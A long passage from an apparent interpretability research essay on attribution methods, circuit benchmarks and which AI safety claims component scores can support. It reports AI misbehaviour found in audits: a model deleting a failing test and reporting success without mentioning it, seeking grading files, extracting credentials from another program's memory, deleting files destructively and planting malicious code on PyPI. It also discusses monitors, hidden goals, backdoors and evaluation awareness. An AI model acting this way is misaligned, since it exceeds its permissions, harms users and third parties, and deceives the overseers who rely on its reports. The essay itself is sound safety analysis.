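EAP-IG's necessity of 0.56 is hard to interpret. The random control set is supposed to contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it. But the average EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of a model's MLP blocks, so too few remain for a matching control. Some of the gap between EAP-IG's 0.56 and RelP's 0.11 may reflect how many MLP blocks each method selects.

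IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up by Li and Subramani in Gemma 2 2B, which used learned features instead of neurons, suggests why. When they ablated the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example. A task-level circuit can therefore omit the features that do the task, even if the scores for each example were good.

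The choice between zero and mean ablation mattered little here. Accuracy losses under the two correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, found that the IOI circuit's score depended heavily on the ablation used. The results probably differ because removing dozens of components and counting right answers is a much coarser test than comparing logits.

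Circuits also vary between variants of one task when the method stays the same. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the top 5% of connections in circuits found on different variants overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant. An overlap of 0.23 between methods is below that range, but it is much closer to that range than to a perfect score of 1.

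### How the standard benchmark scores a circuit

Low overlap doesn't show which method is better. The usual way to decide is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* introduced in 2025. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same question with the answer options in another order. To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces every component outside it with its value on the counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the resulting difference between the two answers' logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

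$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A method submits a ranking of components, and the benchmark computes $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. It reports two summaries. CPR is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better, and a circuit that outperforms the full model loses marks.

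The replacement value affects the result even in the two-vector example. Suppose a circuit contains only $b$, and that on the counterfactual prompt $b$ points the other way while $a$ stays the same.

| Replacement for components outside the circuit | Logit with nothing kept | Logit with only $b$ kept | Logit of the full model | Faithfulness of $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
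| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

When omitted components take their counterfactual values, $b$ alone is a perfect circuit and $a$ is irrelevant. When they are set to zero instead, omitting $a$ makes the circuit outperform the model, which improves CPR and worsens CMD.

The benchmark's use of counterfactual values therefore favours methods that compute their scores from the same pairs of prompts, including attribution patching, EAP-IG and masks trained on such pairs. Direct logit attribution can give a high score to a component that writes the same thing on both prompts. That component then takes a place in a small circuit without improving faithfulness. Using counterfactual values is defensible because every component keeps a value that it takes on some input, and *MIB* acknowledges that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. But a low rank on the benchmark is weak evidence against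 a method designed for a different comparison.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out two further problems with CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. The area also uses a linear scale, so half of it comes from circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from that range alone.

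### Gradients and learned masks

In September 2026 the method from that paper, MAttr, led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Edin and colleagues' GIM had averaged 2.13 in their own tests on four models. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means MAttr's circuits produced much larger logit differences than the full model does.

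MAttr learns its scores by training. At each step it draws a random number $k$ and sets component $i$'s output to a mixture of its own value, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its value on the counterfactual prompt, with weight $1-\alpha_i$. The weights come from the scores $s_i$:

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies during training, one run produces a ranking for circuits of every size.

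Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent in MAttr gives, on average, integrated gradients with the mean score subtracted. This is because all the scores start at zero, so every component is at first the same fraction of the way between the two prompts, and averaging over $k$ averages the gradient along a straight line. Further training changes which other components are on when MAttr evaluates each one. The components that already rank highly are mostly on, whereas a Shapley value gives equal weight to every order. Arora and colleagues also argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because MAttr learns an ordering for a stated goal and its scores need not be complete.

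They retuned the older methods before comparing them. Their version of gradient times input is the attribution patching formula, with the gradient taken at the original prompt. MAttr had a significantly higher CPR than every other method they tested. They also introduced compactness, the share of examples on which the circuit still scores the original answer higher, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On compactness, integrated gradients came close to MAttr or beat it, depending on the units. Older masks, trained for one fixed circuit size, did well on CPR but had lower compactness than even gradient times input. The best method therefore depends on whether one wants a large logit difference or a small circuit that gets the answer right.

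Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make the same point with a newer method that patches sets of components at once. On the benchmark's public test data, one untuned run of the method beat MAttr's released circuits on CMD, on how much damage removing the circuit did, and on how well the removal spared other tasks.

Arora and colleagues found that the rankings from MAttr and the weaker gradient methods differed clearly for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. The stronger methods, including exact patching of one component at a time, gave rankings similar to MAttr's. The first result fits Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small, where ordinary gradients matched real patching closely for attention outputs but poorly for MLP outputs.

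### Rankings checked against exact patching

Benchmarks test a whole ranking at once, but a more direct check is to patch each component individually and compare the measured effects with the scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* for their own method, which extends direct logit attribution to indirect effects. The method carries a token's output direction backwards through the frozen network to find, at each layer, the residual-stream direction that raises the token's logit through all the later layers. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction. The method needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no second prompt.

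Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with exact patching of all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 IOI prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched.

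A rank correlation of around 0.4 is therefore possible even when methods largely agree on which heads matter. This could partly explain the correlation of 0.36 that Li and Subramani found, but not the low overlap they found among the top components. Their Jaccard index was 0.23, whereas sharing 14 of 20 heads gives 0.54. The check by Jantsch and colleagues also covered only one task and left out MLP blocks, where other methods disagree most.

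Their method also uses arbitrary weights, giving half of an attention head's credit to its values and a quarter each to its queries and keys. In a test on factual prompts, rankings of components were best when about 80% of the weight went to the parts that control where and whether information flows, while rankings of input tokens were best when those parts got only 30–50%. The method also doesn't account for interactions between components, and because it explains a single logit, it misses heads that help by suppressing a competing answer.

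### What a direct score misses

A study of long texts shows how direct scores can fail on individual heads but work for a group. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the model has to work it out from a sentence's meaning instead of copying a word. They score a head by how much its output points towards the answer token, counting what it reads from the relevant sentence and subtracting what it reads from an equal length of other text. This is direct logit attribution with a built-in comparison, and they list three things that it leaves out:

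- The final normalisation rescales every contribution.
- Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and may even reverse the sign of its effect.
- Later MLP blocks can turn an output that doesn't point towards the answer into one that does.

Gema and colleagues consider the normalisation harmless to the ranking because it scales every head by roughly the same factor at a given step. This is true if the scale is frozen, but a live scale affects each head differently, as the gradient scores for the two-vector example showed.

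A tuned lens, a linear correction learned for each layer, can in principle account for the normalisation and the later heads, but not for the MLP blocks, which are nonlinear. When Gema and colleagues tried this correction on Gemma-3-27B, it gave a better set of 50 heads but a worse top few.

They also patched heads one at a time, and the top 10 heads by patching and by score had only 2 in common in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Yet the scores worked very well for choosing a group of heads to ablate. Replacing the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B with an average lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000, while doing the same to 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method lowered it only to 0.292. Ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which push towards the answer mainly from irrelevant text, did no more damage than ablating random heads.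 This suggests that the drop isn't simply the result of removing heads that push towards the answer.

The clearest disagreement was in Gemma-3-12B, where several heads in the first layer scored highly but had no effect when patched alone. Gema and colleagues give two explanations and say they can't decide between them. The scores may be wrong because there is so much computation between the first layer and the output. Alternatively, other components may compensate when a single head is patched, in which case patching one head at a time underestimates the heads' importance. Ablating these first-layer heads as a group, without the other high-scoring heads, would help to decide between the two explanations.

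### A head that passed three tests and failed the fourth

Predicting the effect of one intervention correctly doesn't guarantee predicting the effect of another. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested attention heads in three models with 7–8 billion parameters on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The best example is a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract clock times.

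Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activation on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. On this evidence, many researchers would say that the head signals which operation the model should perform.

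Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction to add, this should have made the sum more likely. The sum's log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the increase can't be attributed to an instruction to add.

In the paper's main comparison, all eight heads or sets of heads that could be repaired in this way failed the transfer test. Quirke rightly interprets this with caution. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Other experiments show that the technique can detect a transferable state in some settings. In Qwen, for example, inserting a known task vector into an ambiguous prompt raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector had no effect when the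 prompt contained an explicit instruction to do something else, and the heads were tested under this harder condition. The heads may therefore carry no portable instruction, or this kind of transfer may be too weak to override the prompt.

### Unreliable scores or different questions

Attribution methods may disagree because their scores are unreliable estimates of the same quantity, or because they accurately measure different quantities. Both happen, and some experiments show fairly clearly which explanation applies.

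The MLP results suggest that the methods disagree because some of them are unreliable. Attribution patching is supposed to approximate exact patching, so when the two rank MLP blocks differently, the approximation is wrong. Stronger methods also give similar rankings, which supports the same explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. This also suggests unreliability, because averaging helps most when methods make different errors about the same quantity.

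The strongest evidence that attribution methods disagree because they measure different things comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose experiment on the IOI circuit involves no gradient approximation. When they replaced the outputs of GPT-2 Small's name movers with those from an altered prompt, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. They then held randomly chosen later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged over many such choices. This gave 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads. More accurate measurement would not make the two name-mover figures agree, because they measure different effects. The 0.14 correctly predicts what happens if someone disables the name movers and leaves the rest of the model alone, while the 1.16 is a better guide to what the name movers were doing before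 anyone intervened.

Li and Subramani's result is the most striking disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the methods measure different effects or estimate them badly, because the two methods differ in several ways at once. Their version of RelP takes its gradient at the altered prompt, so it estimates the effect of restoring a component, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the altered prompt and the original. RelP also freezes the attention patterns, so it gives no credit to a component for changing where later heads attend. Both methods are approximations, and the study didn't compare either with exact patching. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total, few enough to patch one by one on a sample of prompts, both by removing each component and by restoring it. The low overlap would reflect a real difference between removing and restoring if each method matched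 a different one of those measurements, but inaccurate scores if neither method matched either measurement.

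## Which safety claims component scores can support

Disagreement between attribution methods matters more for some conclusions than for others. A researcher choosing 20 heads to test can use a ranking that is often wrong, because the tests will expose the mistakes, but a developer can't use one to assure a regulator that no deceptive reasoning influenced a model's answer. Most safety claims based on component scores fall between these two cases, and they depend on different assumptions about the scale, the baseline and the path.

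| Claim | Scale | Baseline | Path | Test that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These components are worth testing | Frozen or live | Any that differs in the behaviour | Any that ranks components usefully | Intervene on the top components and on random ones |
| The behaviour is located in these components | Live | Matched prompts that differ only in the behaviour | Remove and restore the components, singly and together | Try new prompts and other behaviours, and search for backups |
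| Editing or monitoring them will work | Live | The value that the edit will set | The edit itself, at the intended strength | Make the edit and measure the result; for a monitor, count misses and false alarms |
| A given share of the decision came from this cause | Either, if stated | Stated, with a reason | A stated rule for dividing interactions | Show that other defensible choices give a similar share |
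| No hidden cause contributed | Live | Every value the component might otherwise have had | Every combination of components | Plant similar hidden causes and count how many the search misses |

Nobody can fully meet the conditions in the last row, since even ten heads have 1,024 combinations. The test in that row measures how well an incomplete search works.

### Choosing what to test

The best published case for attribution is OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). They studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically of 2 million.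 Researchers can test a feature by steering, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model writes. Steering with every feature would take far too much computation, so they used attribution to pick 100 to test.

They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompts, one misaligned and one acceptable. Let $a$ be the model's activation vector at a middle layer, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the log-loss on an answer. The feature's score is

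$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Each score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the part of the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned answer's, and averaged the differences over 35 pairs.

For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour when used for steering, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. One feature, which responds to heated political argument, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it also had the largest effect, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable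 endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had not expected the two problems to share a feature, so attribution gave them a hypothesis they might not have thought of.

This method uses the average activation as its baseline. It takes an ordinary gradient, so later normalisation scales can respond, but only at a single point instead of along a path. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the estimate is decent only if the gradient stays nearly constant between the average and the actual activation. These shortcuts do little harm when the aim is a shortlist, because a feature that scores too high wastes one steering experiment. A feature that scores too low is a bigger problem, since nobody will test it. The experiment compared two shortlists and doesn't show how many effective features were missing from both.

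Using a feature to steer a well-behaved model towards bad behaviour shows only that the feature can cause such answers. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned model gives stronger evidence that it caused that model's answers.

Anthropic used attribution in a similar way in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model. In some investigations, gradient attribution picked out features that seemed causally important. Anthropic used steering to check findings from its analysis of destructive actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, around the same two steps, treating localising as diagnosis and steering as intervention. Their equations leave out normalisation, as they note interpretability studies often do. The omission is usually harmless when shortlisting components, but it would hide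 one that works like an entropy neuron, for example by making the model less confident in a dangerous answer.

### Locating a behaviour

Saying that refusal "is in" certain heads is a stronger claim than saying those heads are worth testing. It means that they matter for refusal in general, that other heads don't do the same job, and that they don't mainly do something else.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment that partly supports this kind of claim. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. They traced the errors to attention heads that normally attend to the correct option. Harm-detecting features were active at that option and a refusal feature was active at the position attending to it, and together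 they lowered the attention score. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, or about 120 questions.

The baseline is well chosen because the two versions of each question differ only in the stated intent. The intervention also ran on the real model and undid most of the effect. This is good evidence that the feature causes wrong answers in this setting. It is not yet evidence about refusal in general, because the model wasn't declining a request in ordinary conversation. Guessing between two options would also give about 50% accuracy, so that figure alone can't show whether the model withheld answers it had identified or failed to identify them. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary, like work a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

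A behaviour can also depend on features that have become less active. OpenAI's earlier work on emergent misalignment looked at features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice and found several that represent misaligned characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features whose activity fell most. Several of these represent a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they promote aligned behaviour. Both changes therefore contribute to the misalignment.

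Whether an attribution method can detect a feature's absence depends on the baseline. If the baseline is zero, an inactive feature scores zero. If the baseline is the feature's average activation, a feature that is less active than usual can get a positive score for a misaligned answer, provided it normally makes that answer less likely. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula, both factors then change sign, so $\delta_i$ stays positive.

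Evidence from ordinary tasks gives reason not to name whole heads or blocks as the site of a behaviour. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same components, and they argue that this calls into question safety interventions that assume separate circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits' shared core was mostly MLP blocks, and its few attention heads had general-purpose roles. If a refusal circuit had the same make-up, disabling it would affect much more than refusal.

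A test like Quirke's could check a more specific claim, such as that a head carries an instruction to refuse. One would move the head's activation from a harmful request into a matched harmless one and see whether the model starts refusing. As a control, one would move in an activation from another harmless request, which should not cause refusal. Decoding the relevant information from the head would not be enough to support the claim. In Quirke's three models, classifiers could identify the question type from groups of five heads with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy, even though no tested head passed the transfer test.

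### Changing or detecting a behaviour

The place where attribution locates a behaviour is not necessarily the best place to edit the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two match for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in a prompt until the model can no longer recall a fact about it, then restores the original activations layer by layer to see which ones bring the fact back. They also edited the fact at different layers and measured how well each edit worked. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best.

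They also tried versions of the editing task that matched causal tracing more closely. Only one showed much of a relationship between tracing results and editing success, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did. This makes sense because tracing shows where information about the fact passes on its way to the answer, measured against a baseline of noise. An edit changes weights so that different information comes out, and it can do that before or after that point.

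Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the kind of localisation used. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with components chosen because they look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers changed the question format, and they left the model harder to retrain on the original fact. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's result is also more encouraging than that of Hase and colleagues, probably because their score estimates something much closer to the intervention they tested. Both the score and the steering apply to the same direction in the same layer.

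Even then, a score measured at one activation level may not predict the effect of a larger change. In one of the Anthropic investigations, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Researchers found that strengthening the feature and weakening it both made these attempts less common. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, and flagged the task as unsafe and refused when it was strengthened.

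In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the unwanted action more likely, and only stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong, and that the latter dominates when the feature is strong enough. A single score then can't show which way the output will move, as the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies. These experiments used early versions of the model, and the credential result comes from a single transcript, but they show that the problem arises in practice.

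Labels can also mislead. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and let the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, which Anthropic found somewhat unexpected. The negative emotions appear to have led the model to deliberate more before acting. A plan to make the model safer by making it calmer would have failed, and Anthropic could see this only by intervening on the model.

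An edit also needs a test of whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in public models before and after developers tried to make the models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A drop in test accuracy would not have shown whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

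Monitoring is easier to justify in one respect, because a feature that reliably accompanies a behaviour can give a warning even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. Attribution can suggest which features to watch, but a monitor should be judged by how many cases it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering the model with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

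While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features and flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. An automated step filtered out the many uninteresting transcripts, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction, before people reviewed the rest. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for, and eventually found, files containing the grading criteria for its task. In another, a feature for guilt was active when the model emptied files that it couldn't delete because a bug in the training set-up had left it without a tool to do so. The monitor therefore found real problems, but these cases don't show how many it missed.

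### Dividing up a decision

After a model does something harmful, people may want to know how much of the decision came from a given cause, such as the prompt, a feature or a part of the training. Component scores add up to a total, but each component's share depends on the method. In the two-vector example, $b$ supplies 100% of the logit with a frozen scale, 112.5% by the Shapley value, and 354% by integrated gradients with the small constant used earlier. All three are calculated correctly, so a statement such as "70% of the refusal came from this head" means little without the scale, the baseline and the rule for dividing interactions.

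Some useful scores are not parts of a total at all. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method, the feature directions overlap, so several features get credit for the same part of the activation. Adding up the scores gives

$$\sum_i\delta_i=-\,g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}\Big)(a-\bar a).$$

If the directions were perpendicular and there were one for each dimension, the matrix in brackets would leave vectors unchanged, and the scores would add up to the estimated effect of resetting the whole activation. With 2 million directions of length 1 in a space of, say, 10,000 dimensions, the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 200 on average. This does no harm when the scores are used for ranking, as they are in the paper. Turning them into percentages would mean dividing by a total with no clear meaning.

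Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to attribute changes in Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour during training to features becoming more or less active. "Task cheating" and "overeagerness" had become more common than in the base model, while deception and destructive actions had become modestly less common. The causal effect of a feature often changed during training too, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and the change in its activity.

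The part of a change that is due to a feature's activity depends on whether one uses the feature's old effect or its new one, just as the part of a pay gap that is due to schooling depends on which group's returns to schooling one uses. Anthropic had more success with simple searches of the training data for key phrases or commands, which in some cases led to data that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

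People who ask for each cause's share of the credit often want to know whether the model would have acted differently without a particular cause, and researchers can test that directly. Anthropic did so in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to plant malicious code on PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

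The stated belief was therefore not necessary for offensive behaviour, and making it clearer to the model that its actions are real would not reliably have prevented the attack. The experiment doesn't show that the belief contributed 0%, because it may have been enough to cause the behaviour in the original run even if something else was enough in the edited one.

### Ruling out a hidden cause

The hardest claim to support is that something did *not* contribute. Suppose a researcher has found a component that seems to represent deception, and its score for a particular answer is close to zero. Several things could produce that score even if the component matters:

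- **Indirect effects.** The component may act only through later components, which a direct score ignores.
- **Cancellation.** It may promote the answer through one later component and oppose it through another. The two effects could cancel on this prompt but not on the next.
- **Compensation.** If the score comes from an ablation, a backup may have taken over.
- **The scale.** Like $a$ in the two-vector example, the component may act only through the normalisation, which a frozen score leaves out.
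- **Error terms.** The relevant computation may be in the part of the model that the features don't capture.

Better measurements can catch some of the effects that component scores miss. A live total effect includes indirect effects and changes of scale, and ablating components in groups can expose backup components. No comparable measurement exists for error terms, because a researcher can't look up the score of a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain.

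In an example from the Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview was told to repair code that was failing five tests without changing the test files. Its repair made a different test fail, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a second model that turns internal activations into short texts. On about 10% of the tokens, these texts described concerns about grading, such as a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model had written nothing about such concerns. The sparse autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

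If Anthropic had looked only at features, it might have concluded that grading played no part. The verbalizer's output suggests that it did, but Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic trusts it here because the theme recurs on so many tokens. The task instructions weaken that evidence because they had mentioned a reward, which could have prompted the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic also didn't test whether any awareness of a grader affected what the model did. The case shows that the absence of a feature is poor evidence that a thought is absent, but it leaves open what the model was representing.

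Anthropic went further with evaluation awareness. Its tools detected signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly when the text didn't mention it. As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, and it flagged only seven. But a probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. The model mainly became more likely to help users with harmful requests, and the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This is direct evidence that a largely unspoken factor was affecting behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other unspoken factors, or forms of evaluation awareness that the three directions don't capture.

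Planting hidden causes is the best way to find out how far to trust a negative result. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted goal of exploiting flaws in its own training process. The model avoided revealing the goal when asked, but the graphs showed mechanisms serving that goal. An earlier audit had made the goal public, so the study shows that attribution can trace a hidden goal that researchers already know about, but not that it would have found an unknown one.

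Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours to the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find the behaviours. The comparison requires a clean earlier version of the model, which may not exist if the unwanted behaviour arose gradually in training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave AI agents a tool that turns activations into text and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The researchers also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked the findings with independent methods. The tool produces descriptions rather than component scores, so its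 success isn't evidence for additive attribution, but it does suggest that auditors looking for hidden causes should not rely on scores alone.

Tests with planted causes support only modest claims. If an audit finds all of 20 planted causes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require finding all of 299 planted causes, and the result would still apply only to causes like the planted ones.

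### Two judgements from late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It gives four kinds of support: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. A defender of interpretability can fairly point out that such an argument doesn't depend on any single tool, let alone one near-zero score.

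*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definition of misalignment from the report it discusses. A computation is misaligned if a well-informed person would find it clearly objectionable and it influences, or could plausibly influence, the output. It "need not be observable", and scheming within a single pass through the network counts. Under this definition, even a perfectly accurate score of zero for a component's effect on one answer would not rule out misalignment in that component, because its computation might influence a different answer.

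In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was most likely low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They criticise the argument as a whole, so their review is not a verdict on component scores, but it does concern the same step, from not finding misalignment to concluding that there is none.

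Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. In December, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider these text-based tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but that judgement does not cover additive attribution.

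Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Both teams still try to explain particular failures. Lindsey writes that the need for such investigations is growing, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An investigator can make good use of component scores when there is a specific failure to explain and the model can be rerun to check each suspected component.
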